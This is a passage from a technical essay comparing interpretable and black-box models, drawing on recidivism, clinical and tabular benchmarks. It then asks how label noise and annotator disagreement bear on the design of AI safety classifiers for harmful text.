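| 100,000 | 10% + 2% = 12% | 15% + 0.5% = 15.5% |

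With 1,000 examples, the interpretable model is ten points more accurate, even though no model in its class is as good as the best black box. With 100,000, the black box leads by 3.5 points, and more data would widen its lead to nearly five. If both classes had an approximation error of 10%, the interpretable model would lead in every row. Dziugaite and colleagues see the argument from many good models as describing a case where restricting the class raises approximation error only a little and lowers estimation error by more.

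A company with millions of labeled prompts is near the bottom of the table. A team with only a few hundred examples of a new kind of harm may not belong at the top, because black-box safety classifiers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of other text. These classifiers may therefore need far fewer labeled examples than their size suggests. Dziugaite and colleagues also note that the bound describes the worst case and that actual errors can be much lower.

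Clean labels can help the black box further, because the bound on estimation error can shrink like d/n instead of √(d/n) when the best model in a class makes almost no errors. Suppose d is 100 for a black-box class that contains a nearly perfect model, and 25 for an interpretable class that does not. With n = 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 100/10,000 = 1% for the black box and √(25/10,000) = 5% for the interpretable model. The larger class then has both a lower bound on estimation error and a lower approximation error.

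A program often fails to find the model that best fits the training data, though the example so far has assumed that the developer's program does. The resulting shortfall is the optimization error. Dziugaite and colleagues measure it on the training data, but it can also be measured on new cases and added to the table as a third term. If the program returns a rule list four points worse than the best one, the tie at 9,000 examples becomes a four-point lead for the black box.

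Requiring a readable form can make this search much harder. Consider the rule "flag the prompt if A, B or C holds", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all be met. Under a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn every such rule if it must write its answer in that form. An efficient algorithm exists if it can instead write the rule as a long list of statements that must all hold, each of the form "x, y or z is true", where x, y and z can each be any input or its opposite. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 40³ = 64,000 possible statements, and the algorithm keeps those that hold for every harmful example.

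The long list can label every prompt exactly as the short rule does, but hardly anyone could read it. It also needs more data, because the main factor in the bound on the number of examples needed rises from 60 to 8,000. This is a worst-case result that assumes some short rule fits the data perfectly, though programs such as CORELS can be fast on real data.

The analysis also treats the data as fixed, so it leaves out gains like the one Rudin reports from the power-grid project, where interpretable models helped correct the records.

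### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it can be a mistake to accept a less accurate model in order to understand it. He pointed to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works.

But plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer and dying more often.

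London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge so well that an explanation of its design is good evidence that it will stand. In medicine, where people know less about causes, an explanation proves little and testing matters more, so choosing a less accurate diagnostic model for its simplicity puts patients at risk. London would still restrict each black box to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and would have developers try it on data from several settings, compare it with current practice in trials and keep checking it after release.

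Developers have to judge a safety classifier by counting its mistakes, much as researchers judge a drug by running trials, because no theory lets them work out from a prompt's wording whether it will lead to harm. Small differences in accuracy add up at scale. If a service receives 100 million prompts a day and 1% are harmful, an interpretable model whose recall is four percentage points lower at the same false positive rate misses 40,000 more harmful prompts a day. Anyone who prefers the interpretable model needs to name a benefit that outweighs those misses.

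Fairness is one possible reason to require interpretability. But Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability has no precise meaning and is often just a means to an end, such as justification or non-discrimination. People who demand it mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. For example, a developer can test whether a safety classifier discriminates by comparing its false positive rates on harmless prompts in several dialects, without looking inside the model.

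Requiring classifiers to be simple may even make them less fair. Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proves within a formal framework that every simple classifier can be replaced with a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. However, the improvement could be tiny, and someone would still have to find the better classifier.

Krishnan's complaint about vagueness matters less once a developer specifies the model's form, such as a list of at most ten rules. Testing also cannot serve every purpose. For example, a user may want to know why a company suspended their account, and they can't learn that from the classifier's overall error rate.

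### What testing can miss

Hoadley, the credit-score designer who disagreed with Breiman, warned that good results on test data do not guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman agreed and recommended collecting new data when they do. That works if someone notices the change before it does much damage. Safety classifiers also face people who deliberately rewrite their prompts to get past them.

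A high test score can also depend on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but has nothing to do with harm. Suppose the contractors who write harmful prompts for a dataset put "for a novel I'm writing" in 90% of them, and the phrase appears in 1% of the harmless prompts. A classifier that looks only for this phrase has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on test prompts from the same source. If only 20% of harmful prompts from real users contain the phrase, recall drops to 20% after launch, and the classifier also blocks harmless prompts from novelists who use it. Anyone reading a rule list could see the phrase, but a developer using a black box would have to suspect it first and then compare prompts with and without it.

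Grote raises a similar concern about health care in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that opacity is a problem there because it can make it harder to ensure that a model generalizes and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it.

London discusses a well-known neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would put them in danger. London argues that the fault would lie in using the model for an untested purpose, and that people can also misread an interpretable model by mistaking its associations for causes. This is a fair point, but the hospital has to realize that it is using the model for a different purpose, and a visible rule about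 asthma would make that easier.

Interpretable classifiers still need testing, because reading a model's weights can miss errors. False positives from Shire and Kim's small classifiers jumped after a model update, but rereading the classifiers' weights would not have revealed this because those weights had not changed.

Hidden flaws are more dangerous when nobody checks the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. By that reasoning, opacity is more worrying in a safety classifier that refuses requests on its own than in one that only sends them for a second check.

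### Two tests in public policy

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of black-box and interpretable models. They also tested whether interpretable models are easier to understand, as people on both sides tend to assume. One task was to predict which students would fail, using records of 1,044 Portuguese students. The other was to predict which homes would sell for at least $645,000, using records of 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington. For each task they trained three black boxes, a decision tree and three linear models.

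The researchers assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured precision among the 25% of cases that each model scored highest, as well as overall accuracy.

| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
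| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Accuracy differed by about one point in both tasks, but the black box had a seven-point lead in precision on the housing task. A safety classifier also has to work at a strict threshold, where models with similar overall accuracy could still differ in ways that matter. Rudin would object that the interpretable models did not include an additive model or an optimized tree, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

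Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model. They had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did about equally well with both types, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many participants shown a decision tree picked the input at the top or at one of the ends as the most important, even though the instructions identified which inputs mattered most.

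Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can overwhelm people, and that people may understand what a model does without knowing how it works, much as they can use a television without knowing how it makes a picture. But participants in this study saw how important each input was to the black-box models overall, and some also saw an explanation of the individual prediction, so the models were not completely opaque. The wording of the question about the most important input also confused some participants. More importantly for safety classifiers, participants did not have to find a mistake in a model in either task, such as a rule that flags everyone who says they are writing a novel.

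## What comparisons in criminal justice and medicine found

Much of the argument about accuracy is based on court records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a proprietary risk score called COMPAS. ProPublica, a news organization, published data on 7,214 defendants from 2013 and 2014, including whether each reoffended within two years. Both supporters and critics of interpretable models have since used these data.

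### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS starts from a 137-item questionnaire. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) uses the COMPAS documentation to describe how the answers become a score. The program combines the items into subscales, such as criminal involvement and substance abuse. It multiplies each subscale, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest by secret weights, and adds up the results. It then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

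Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran CORELS on the Broward County records. It produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
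4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In CORELS, this counts as three rules plus a default. In ten rounds of testing on held-out records, its lists were right for 66.5% of defendants on average, and COMPAS was right for 66.0%. Results varied by almost two points from round to round, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. According to Rudin, the two also have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. Neither is very accurate. In one sample of 1,000 of these defendants, 48% reoffended, so always predicting "no arrest" would have been right 52% of the time.

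A reader can find grounds to object to the list within a minute. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A court may find that unacceptable, and Rudin describes sex as an optional input. The list also ignores how serious the current charge is. So does COMPAS. Judges are instructed to combine the COMPAS score with the current crime themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

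The match with COMPAS is limited evidence about accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and Rudin points out that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. A readable model could therefore match COMPAS and still be less accurate than the best available black box. The comparison with random forests is more useful. Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were as accurate as forests on the Broward data. They found the same with New York police records, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon on a person they had stopped. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of work on predicting reoffending, likewise concludes that logistic regression and random forests perform about equally well.

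There are other good small models besides the one CORELS found. In their 2024 article on the Rashomon effect, Rudin and colleagues display the 1,365 best small decision trees for the Broward data. A court could search these trees for one that doesn't use sex as a factor.

A yes-or-no list doesn't show how likely an arrest is, and its accuracy figure doesn't reflect that omission. A judge choosing among release, supervision and detention needs to know whether a defendant's risk is 20% or 45%, but this list gives "no arrest" for both. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their models don't account for the different harms of the two kinds of mistake. A scorecard that gives a risk for each total would be more useful to the judge and is nearly as easy to read.

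### Two inputs and untrained people

Even three rules may be more than the task needs. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The inputs were age and the number of previous convictions, and Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the model's accuracy as 67%. With seven inputs, logistic regression reached 66.6%, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

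Dressel and Farid paid people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and guess whether each would reoffend. Each person judged 50 defendants, and 20 people judged each of 1,000 defendants. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reports from the same data that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with a mean of 62%. The majority vote of each group of 20 was right 67.0% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS.

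The owner of COMPAS, equivant, replied quickly in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company objects that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs, such as help with finding a job. It also suspects that Dressel and Farid tested the two-input model on the data they had used to fit it, which would inflate its accuracy. A linear model with two inputs has only three numbers to fit, so with thousands of defendants it can hardly overfit, though a large model could. The company also saw the result as favorable to COMPAS, since a good independent method had only matched it.

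Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who work on risk assessment, raised the better objection in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the volunteers had an unfair advantage. The descriptions the volunteers read contained almost nothing but known risk factors, while a judge has to pick these out from pages of statements about family, work and the victim. The volunteers also learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out about their own decisions.

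Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new volunteers. They first repeated the original setup and got similar results. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a logistic regression given the same facts as the volunteers 68%. When they changed the task to predicting violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk.

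Always predicting "no" would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues compared rankings as well. One dataset came from a southwestern state where 9% of offenders returned to prison and officials used a checklist called the LSI-R. Volunteers ranked offenders by risk using 15 facts about each. The half they ranked riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the checklist and 80% for logistic regression.

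These experiments restore the case for using an algorithm, but they don't support using a black box, because the model that beat people was a logistic regression. They also weaken the claim that two inputs are enough. When Lin and colleagues gave their regression ten additional facts, such as employment and drug use, it got better at ranking people by risk. Its share of correct predictions barely changed, because so few people reoffend that the best guess is almost always "no", whatever else is known about them.

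Bansak found a similar small advantage for complex models when checking predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. If a model gives 100 people a 30% risk, about 30 of them should reoffend. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. For someone who does not reoffend, a 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.81 and a 60% forecast has one of 0.36. The volunteers' votes, read as probabilities, were overconfident. Logistic regression did clearly better, and boosted trees did slightly better still. A court that uses exact probabilities might therefore lose a little accuracy by choosing the simpler model.

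### Mistakes on the form

Rudin argues that a model with many inputs also loses accuracy in use because people make mistakes when entering them. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each entry wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a form with k entries has at least one error is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Entries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 28 | 25% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 3 | 3% |

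Rudin uses the top row because COMPAS collects more than 130 items, and says only that more than half of the forms would contain an error. That row probably overstates the chance of an error in any one score. The subscales that Rudin and colleagues list for the general risk score draw on 26 questionnaire items, or 28 entries with the two ages. The company's figure of six inputs gives a much lower chance, but it may count a whole subscale as one input, and a mistyped answer would still change the subscale.

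The formula also treats all errors alike. One wrong answer among 28 might change a COMPAS score slightly or not at all, but with the three-rule list, typing 4 prior offenses instead of 3 for a 30-year-old reverses the prediction. The 66.0% for COMPAS already reflects any mistakes that clerks in Broward County made, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

The better argument for the short form is that a defendant can check it. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores. They couldn't tell whether these were typing errors, faults in the calculation or correct results, because nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores. People have received wrong scores because their criminal histories were incorrect, and had no way to correct the errors after the decision. But readable models don't prevent such errors by themselves.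 Rudin and colleagues mention a mistake with a transparent scoring system that led to the release of someone who then committed a murder while on bail.

Secrecy may also have hidden a discrepancy between the formula and its documentation. According to the documentation, the score falls by the same amount for every year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting the lowest raw score at each age. Those scores should belong to people with no earlier record and the lowest value on every subscale, so they should differ only because of age and lie on a straight line. Instead, the general score drops by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that. The test relies on assumptions that only the company could confirm, but other analysts, including ProPublica, had assumed the line was straight.

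### Pneumonia and asthma

In the other famous example, from medicine, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another team had trained a rule-learning program on the same data, and it learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

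The rule matched the records because these patients had gone straight to intensive care. In a hypothetical example, patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death with ordinary care and 6% in intensive care, while other patients have an 11% risk. The records would show only the 6% risk for patients with asthma, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send them home, even though their risk without intensive care is 20%.

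The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they could not see it in the weights. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed it either, because those patients had received the same care and using the pattern made predictions more accurate. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, which they knew about, but they worried more about similar patterns no one had noticed, so they recommended logistic regression for use on patients despite its much lower AUROC.

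Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with data on 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used an additive model and a version that also includes selected pairs of inputs. They tried the same methods on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in the hospital within 30 days. The results are AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
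|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Black-box models did not perform meaningfully better than the additive models on either task. Logistic regression scored about three points lower on readmission, which suggests that nonlinear effects of individual variables matter more there than complex interactions between variables.

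The additive model displayed the asthma effect as a negative contribution to risk. A doctor could recognize it as an effect of treatment, and an engineer could then remove or redraw that term without retraining the rest of the model. The neural network had no such term to edit. Someone could have tested it by switching asthma on and off for the same patient and comparing the predictions, but only a person who already suspected asthma would think to run that test.

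The readmission model is also hard to check in full, because its data had nearly 4,000 inputs, too many for anyone to study the curve for each one. A doctor can look at the few curves that contributed most to one patient's score, but a misleading curve for a rare condition could go unnoticed for years.

### Seventy-one clinical studies and one scorecard

Christodoulou and colleagues tried to find out what usually happens in medicine, which one well-chosen example can't show. Their review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (2019), covered 71 studies that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, with 282 comparisons in all.

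They sorted the comparisons by how likely the study design was to favor one side, for example by choosing inputs using the test data. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning scored higher by an average of 0.34 on the scale they used, log(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)). With a difference that large, if logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75, machine learning would have one of 0.81.

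So the apparent advantage of machine learning came from the less careful studies. But the estimated difference of zero has a margin of error of ±0.18, so for that same regression the average competitor could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The typical study was also small, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 inputs, which favors simple models. The review also counts single decision trees as machine learning, which lowers the machine learning average. It is good evidence about ordinary clinical datasets but provides little evidence about datasets with a million patients.

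According to Rudin, physicians have developed hundreds of scorecards, mostly by hand. An algorithm produced a newer one, 2HELPS2B, which estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure. This helps doctors decide how long to record the patient's brain waves with an electroencephalogram (EEG). Struck and colleagues introduced it in 2017 using 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients. A patient gets two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity and one point for each of five other findings, such as an earlier seizure. The risk is about 5% for a total of 0, 27% for a total of 2, and 73% for a total of 4. The scorecard's AUROC was 0.819.

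A doctor can memorize the score and work it out at the bedside, but most of the judgment goes into producing the inputs. A trained specialist first has to look through hours of a recording and decide whether it contains a rhythmic burst. The scorecard is an interpretable model of what the specialist saw, so its AUROC of 0.819 doesn't show how well a neural network might do with the raw recording.

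### Additive models against newer competitors

Boosted trees have improved since these studies, and tabular foundation models now rival them. These are large neural networks that have been trained on a huge number of other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. Additive models have also improved, and several papers from 2026 compare the current versions.

In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) tested models on 1,000 random splits of each of six standard datasets. The additive model in the table is the explainable boosting machine, which builds each input's curve from many tiny trees. The researchers turned off its option to combine inputs. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees.

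| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive model | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.866 | 0.011 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.013 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.023 |
| Income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 0.014 |

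XGBoost is ahead on all six datasets, by an average of about 0.01 in AUROC. Results on the smaller datasets varied by about 0.02 between splits, so no single gap on those is convincing, but its lead on all six probably reflects a real, small advantage. Its lead over plain logistic regression is two to five times as large on most of the datasets, so a developer who tries only logistic regression will overestimate how much accuracy a readable model loses.

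Zhao and Welsch's own model is stricter. It turns each input into a few flags with fixed cutoffs and adds up their weights. In data on patients with a chronic liver disease, one flag marks a platelet count of 137 or less. Of the patients with that flag, 68% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% overall. The model scores 0.004 to 0.040 below XGBoost, but its score fell less than the other models' scores when the researchers deleted values or added noise to the test data in three of the datasets. This is relevant to Rudin's point about badly completed forms, since a missing value triggers no flag. A model that is slightly less accurate on clean data could therefore do as well as the others in a hospital where many forms are incomplete.

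Interpretable models lose more accuracy when the effect of one input depends on another. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared an additive model with XGBoost at predicting hourly bicycle rentals in one city. The root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake but counts big mistakes more heavily, was 99.8 rentals for the additive model and 40.6 for XGBoost. On income data, the two methods tied with an AUROC of 0.928.

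The bicycle data are hard for an additive model to fit because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day, when people commute, and subtracts 122 on a day off. A single curve for the hour averages these two effects, so it is inaccurate for both kinds of day.

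One remedy is to let the additive model use pairs of inputs. This cut Koike's error from 99.8 to 49.4, closing 85% of the gap to XGBoost. But it makes the model harder to read, because each pair needs a colored map instead of a curve and the hour appears in several maps. The paper on conditional effects instead proposes drawing two curves for the hour, labeled "working day" and "day off". Both kinds of model count as interpretable, but in a study with 25 participants, people correctly answered only 54% of questions about the model with such curves and 34% with the maps.

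That paper also covers the widest range of data. XGBoost beat the plain additive model on 12 of the 14 datasets that involved predicting a number, but on only 5 of the 10 that involved predicting a category. Where there was a gap, the labeled curves typically closed about a third of it. Safety classifiers predict a category, so those 10 datasets are the closer comparison, though none of them consists of text.

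Foundation models may have again raised the accuracy that interpretable models need to match. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six methods on small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 inputs. TabPFN, a foundation model trained entirely on artificial tables, had the best average rank at 1.63. An additive model with four combinations of inputs came second at 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. A single decision tree was last at 4.78.

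Ranks don't show how large the gap between two methods is. The additive model's result also depended partly on TabPFN, because the researchers had used TabPFN to find out which combinations of inputs to include. This is a sensible way to use a black box, since it produces a model with four extra terms that people can inspect. But developers can only do this when the inputs already have names.

### Images

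A medical photograph consists of millions of pixels rather than such inputs. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, allows an unusually direct comparison because one group built nearly the same program with and without deep learning. The older version used hand-designed methods to find signs of disease. The newer one, which Abràmoff and colleagues described in 2016, used neural networks trained to find lesions such as hemorrhages.

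In a public set of photographs from 874 people, both versions caught 96.8% of those with disease that needed a referral. The older version wrongly flagged 40.6% of the others, and the newer version 13.0%. In a clinic with 1,000 patients who don't need a referral, that is 406 needless referrals against 130. AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.980, which makes the improvement look much smaller than the drop in needless referrals does.

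The gap of almost 28 points shows how much accuracy can depend on the step from pixels to findings, which a person does when using a scorecard. It doesn't exactly measure the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, because the older program was not interpretable in Rudin's strict sense.

Image networks can also have a problem like the one in the asthma case. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine, and hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A network that relies on such a cue could score well on test images and then fail in a hospital with different equipment, so part of a black box's lead in testing may disappear there.

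Readable models came within a point or two in the studies where people had already turned the raw information into meaningful variables. A clerk had counted prior offenses, a laboratory had measured platelets, or a specialist had named the pattern in the brain waves. The outcomes were also uncertain, because whether a person reoffends or returns to the hospital depends on much that isn't recorded, and this limits how much any model can outperform the others. The wide gaps come from photographs, where the program has to find the variables itself, and from the bicycle data, where the variables are named but their effects depend heavily on one another.

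## Whether the argument from many good models holds for harmful text

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems, such as predicting who will reoffend. She counts language among the non-noisy problems, in which the input determines the label. The 2025 essay on Breiman gives the example of a photograph of a chair, which always contains a chair. She writes that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language but "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

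By that division, a safety classifier should be a black box, because its input is language. But people disagree about whether a text is harmful much more than about whether something is a chair, so harmful text might belong with the noisy problems. Even then, the argument from many good models would hold only if some readable model gave nearly the same answers as an accurate black box.

### Uncertain outcomes and disputed labels

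With parole, the labels are noisy because nobody can know on the day of release who will reoffend. Safety classification sometimes involves the same kind of uncertainty, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker could type the same question about a failing virus experiment, and only the attacker would do harm with the answer. Harm also depends on how the AI system responds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for prompts with labels for whole exchanges in a corpus of 42,000 prompt-response pairs. The two often differed, mostly because the AI system had answered a malicious prompt safely. Even the worst model family gave harmful responses only 5.55% of the time on average.

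Most safety labels instead record whether a text breaks a policy. The text and the policy together should be enough to decide that, much as a photograph is enough to decide whether it shows a chair. People still disagree about these labels, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by labeling the whole exchange when they were told to label only the response. The policy may be vague, like a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention teachers who quote it. Or annotators may have different values, so one finds a joke hateful that another finds harmless.

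None of these reasons limits how well a classifier can do, whereas with parole there may be nothing more to learn from the file. Better training prevents some mistakes, and a clear ruling fixes a vague policy. Differences in values are fairly stable, since someone who objects to a joke today will probably object to a similar one tomorrow. A classifier that learns the policy better will block more of the right texts, even if wrong labels in the test set keep its score from rising.

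Wrong labels alone don't make a problem suitable for simple models. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. A wrong label doesn't change what a photograph shows, and large neural networks still perform best at classifying these images.

The theory in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* doesn't separate the two kinds of noise. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and they count clerical errors among the causes. A wrong label makes training harder whatever its cause. But a developer can correct a clerical error or outweigh it with more examples, while the uncertainty in predicting future events remains.

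### How often annotators disagree

*WildGuard* (2024) describes a widely used test set of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each labeled by three people. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether the response was, and 0.72 for whether the AI system had refused. If half the prompts are harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agree on about 78% of them, compared with 50% by chance. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports the same kappa for prompts that a strong safety classifier had gotten wrong. Its annotators used a four-point scale, and most of their disagreements were by one point.

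When harm is rare, disagreement can look minor as a percentage of all exchanges. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labeled the same 1,050 exchanges, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. They therefore disagreed on at least 58 exchanges, which is 5.5% of the total but more than a third of those the first person marked as harmful.

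Majority voting removes some of the labeling noise. If each of three annotators independently mislabels 13% of prompts, any two will agree about 77% of the time, close to the *WildGuard* figure, but the majority will be wrong on only about 5% of prompts. The 5% estimate is optimistic, because two annotators who share a misunderstanding of the policy will outvote the one who read it correctly.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco tested very detailed definitions of harm, including one for harassment that is over 300 lines long. They gave the definitions to human annotators and to three language models from different companies, and asked them whether the user in each of 392 test conversations intended harm. The table shows how often three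 raters were not unanimous.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Nonviolent crime ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs. People often put such conversations in a neighboring category, such as financial harm, and also flagged alarming language that the written rules did not cover, such as death threats with no identifiable target. When one language model applied different companies' definitions of nonviolent crime to the same conversations, its labels differed on 21% to 59% of them. On real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document reduced disagreement between language models by a factor of up to 57.

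Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since they could share a mistake. But a longer definition would not make random outcomes predictable. These results suggest that harmful text is mostly a non-noisy problem with unreliable labels, and that the rule behind the labels is complicated. When the rule is complicated, Rudin and her colleagues expect that few good models exist and that simple ones will probably lose accuracy.

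Clear definitions don't remove all disagreement over labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three language models label 32,460 items from nine existing datasets. The models agreed completely on 62%, a demanding test that required the same categories of harm as well as the same verdict, and people decided the rest. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations, nearly 1,900 for each, but still concludes that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

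### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose a classifier's true error is e, and someone flips a random share r of the test labels. The classifier now appears wrong in two situations. Either it is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability e(1 − r), or it is right and the label is flipped, which has probability (1 − e)r. Adding these gives the measured error:

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

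For two classifiers with true errors e₁ and e₂, the r at the front cancels when we subtract, so the measured gap is (1 − 2r)(e₂ − e₁). Here is how a true gap of ten points would look:

| Labels flipped | Black box | Interpretable model | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 9 points |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A noisy benchmark can therefore hide most of a loss of accuracy. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. When both classifiers label the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree contribute to the gap, and flipping the benchmark's labels doesn't change the number of disagreements. With 30% of labels flipped, the measured gap is 0.4 times its true size, so detecting it with the same confidence takes at least 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 times as many prompts.

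If the flip rate r is known, dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2r recovers the true gap. A flip rate of 30% is probably too high for a test set labeled by majority vote, and at 5% the distortion is small. But the derivation assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, while real labeling errors are concentrated in hard cases.

Semenova and colleagues also give a version of the formula in which each label has its own chance of being flipped. It implies that only labels for cases on which the two classifiers disagree affect the gap. If the black box is right and the interpretable model wrong on 100 of 1,000 test prompts, and they give the same answers on the other 900, the true gap is ten points. If annotators mislabeled 30 of those 100 prompts and no others, the measured gap is four points, even though only 3% of all labels are wrong.

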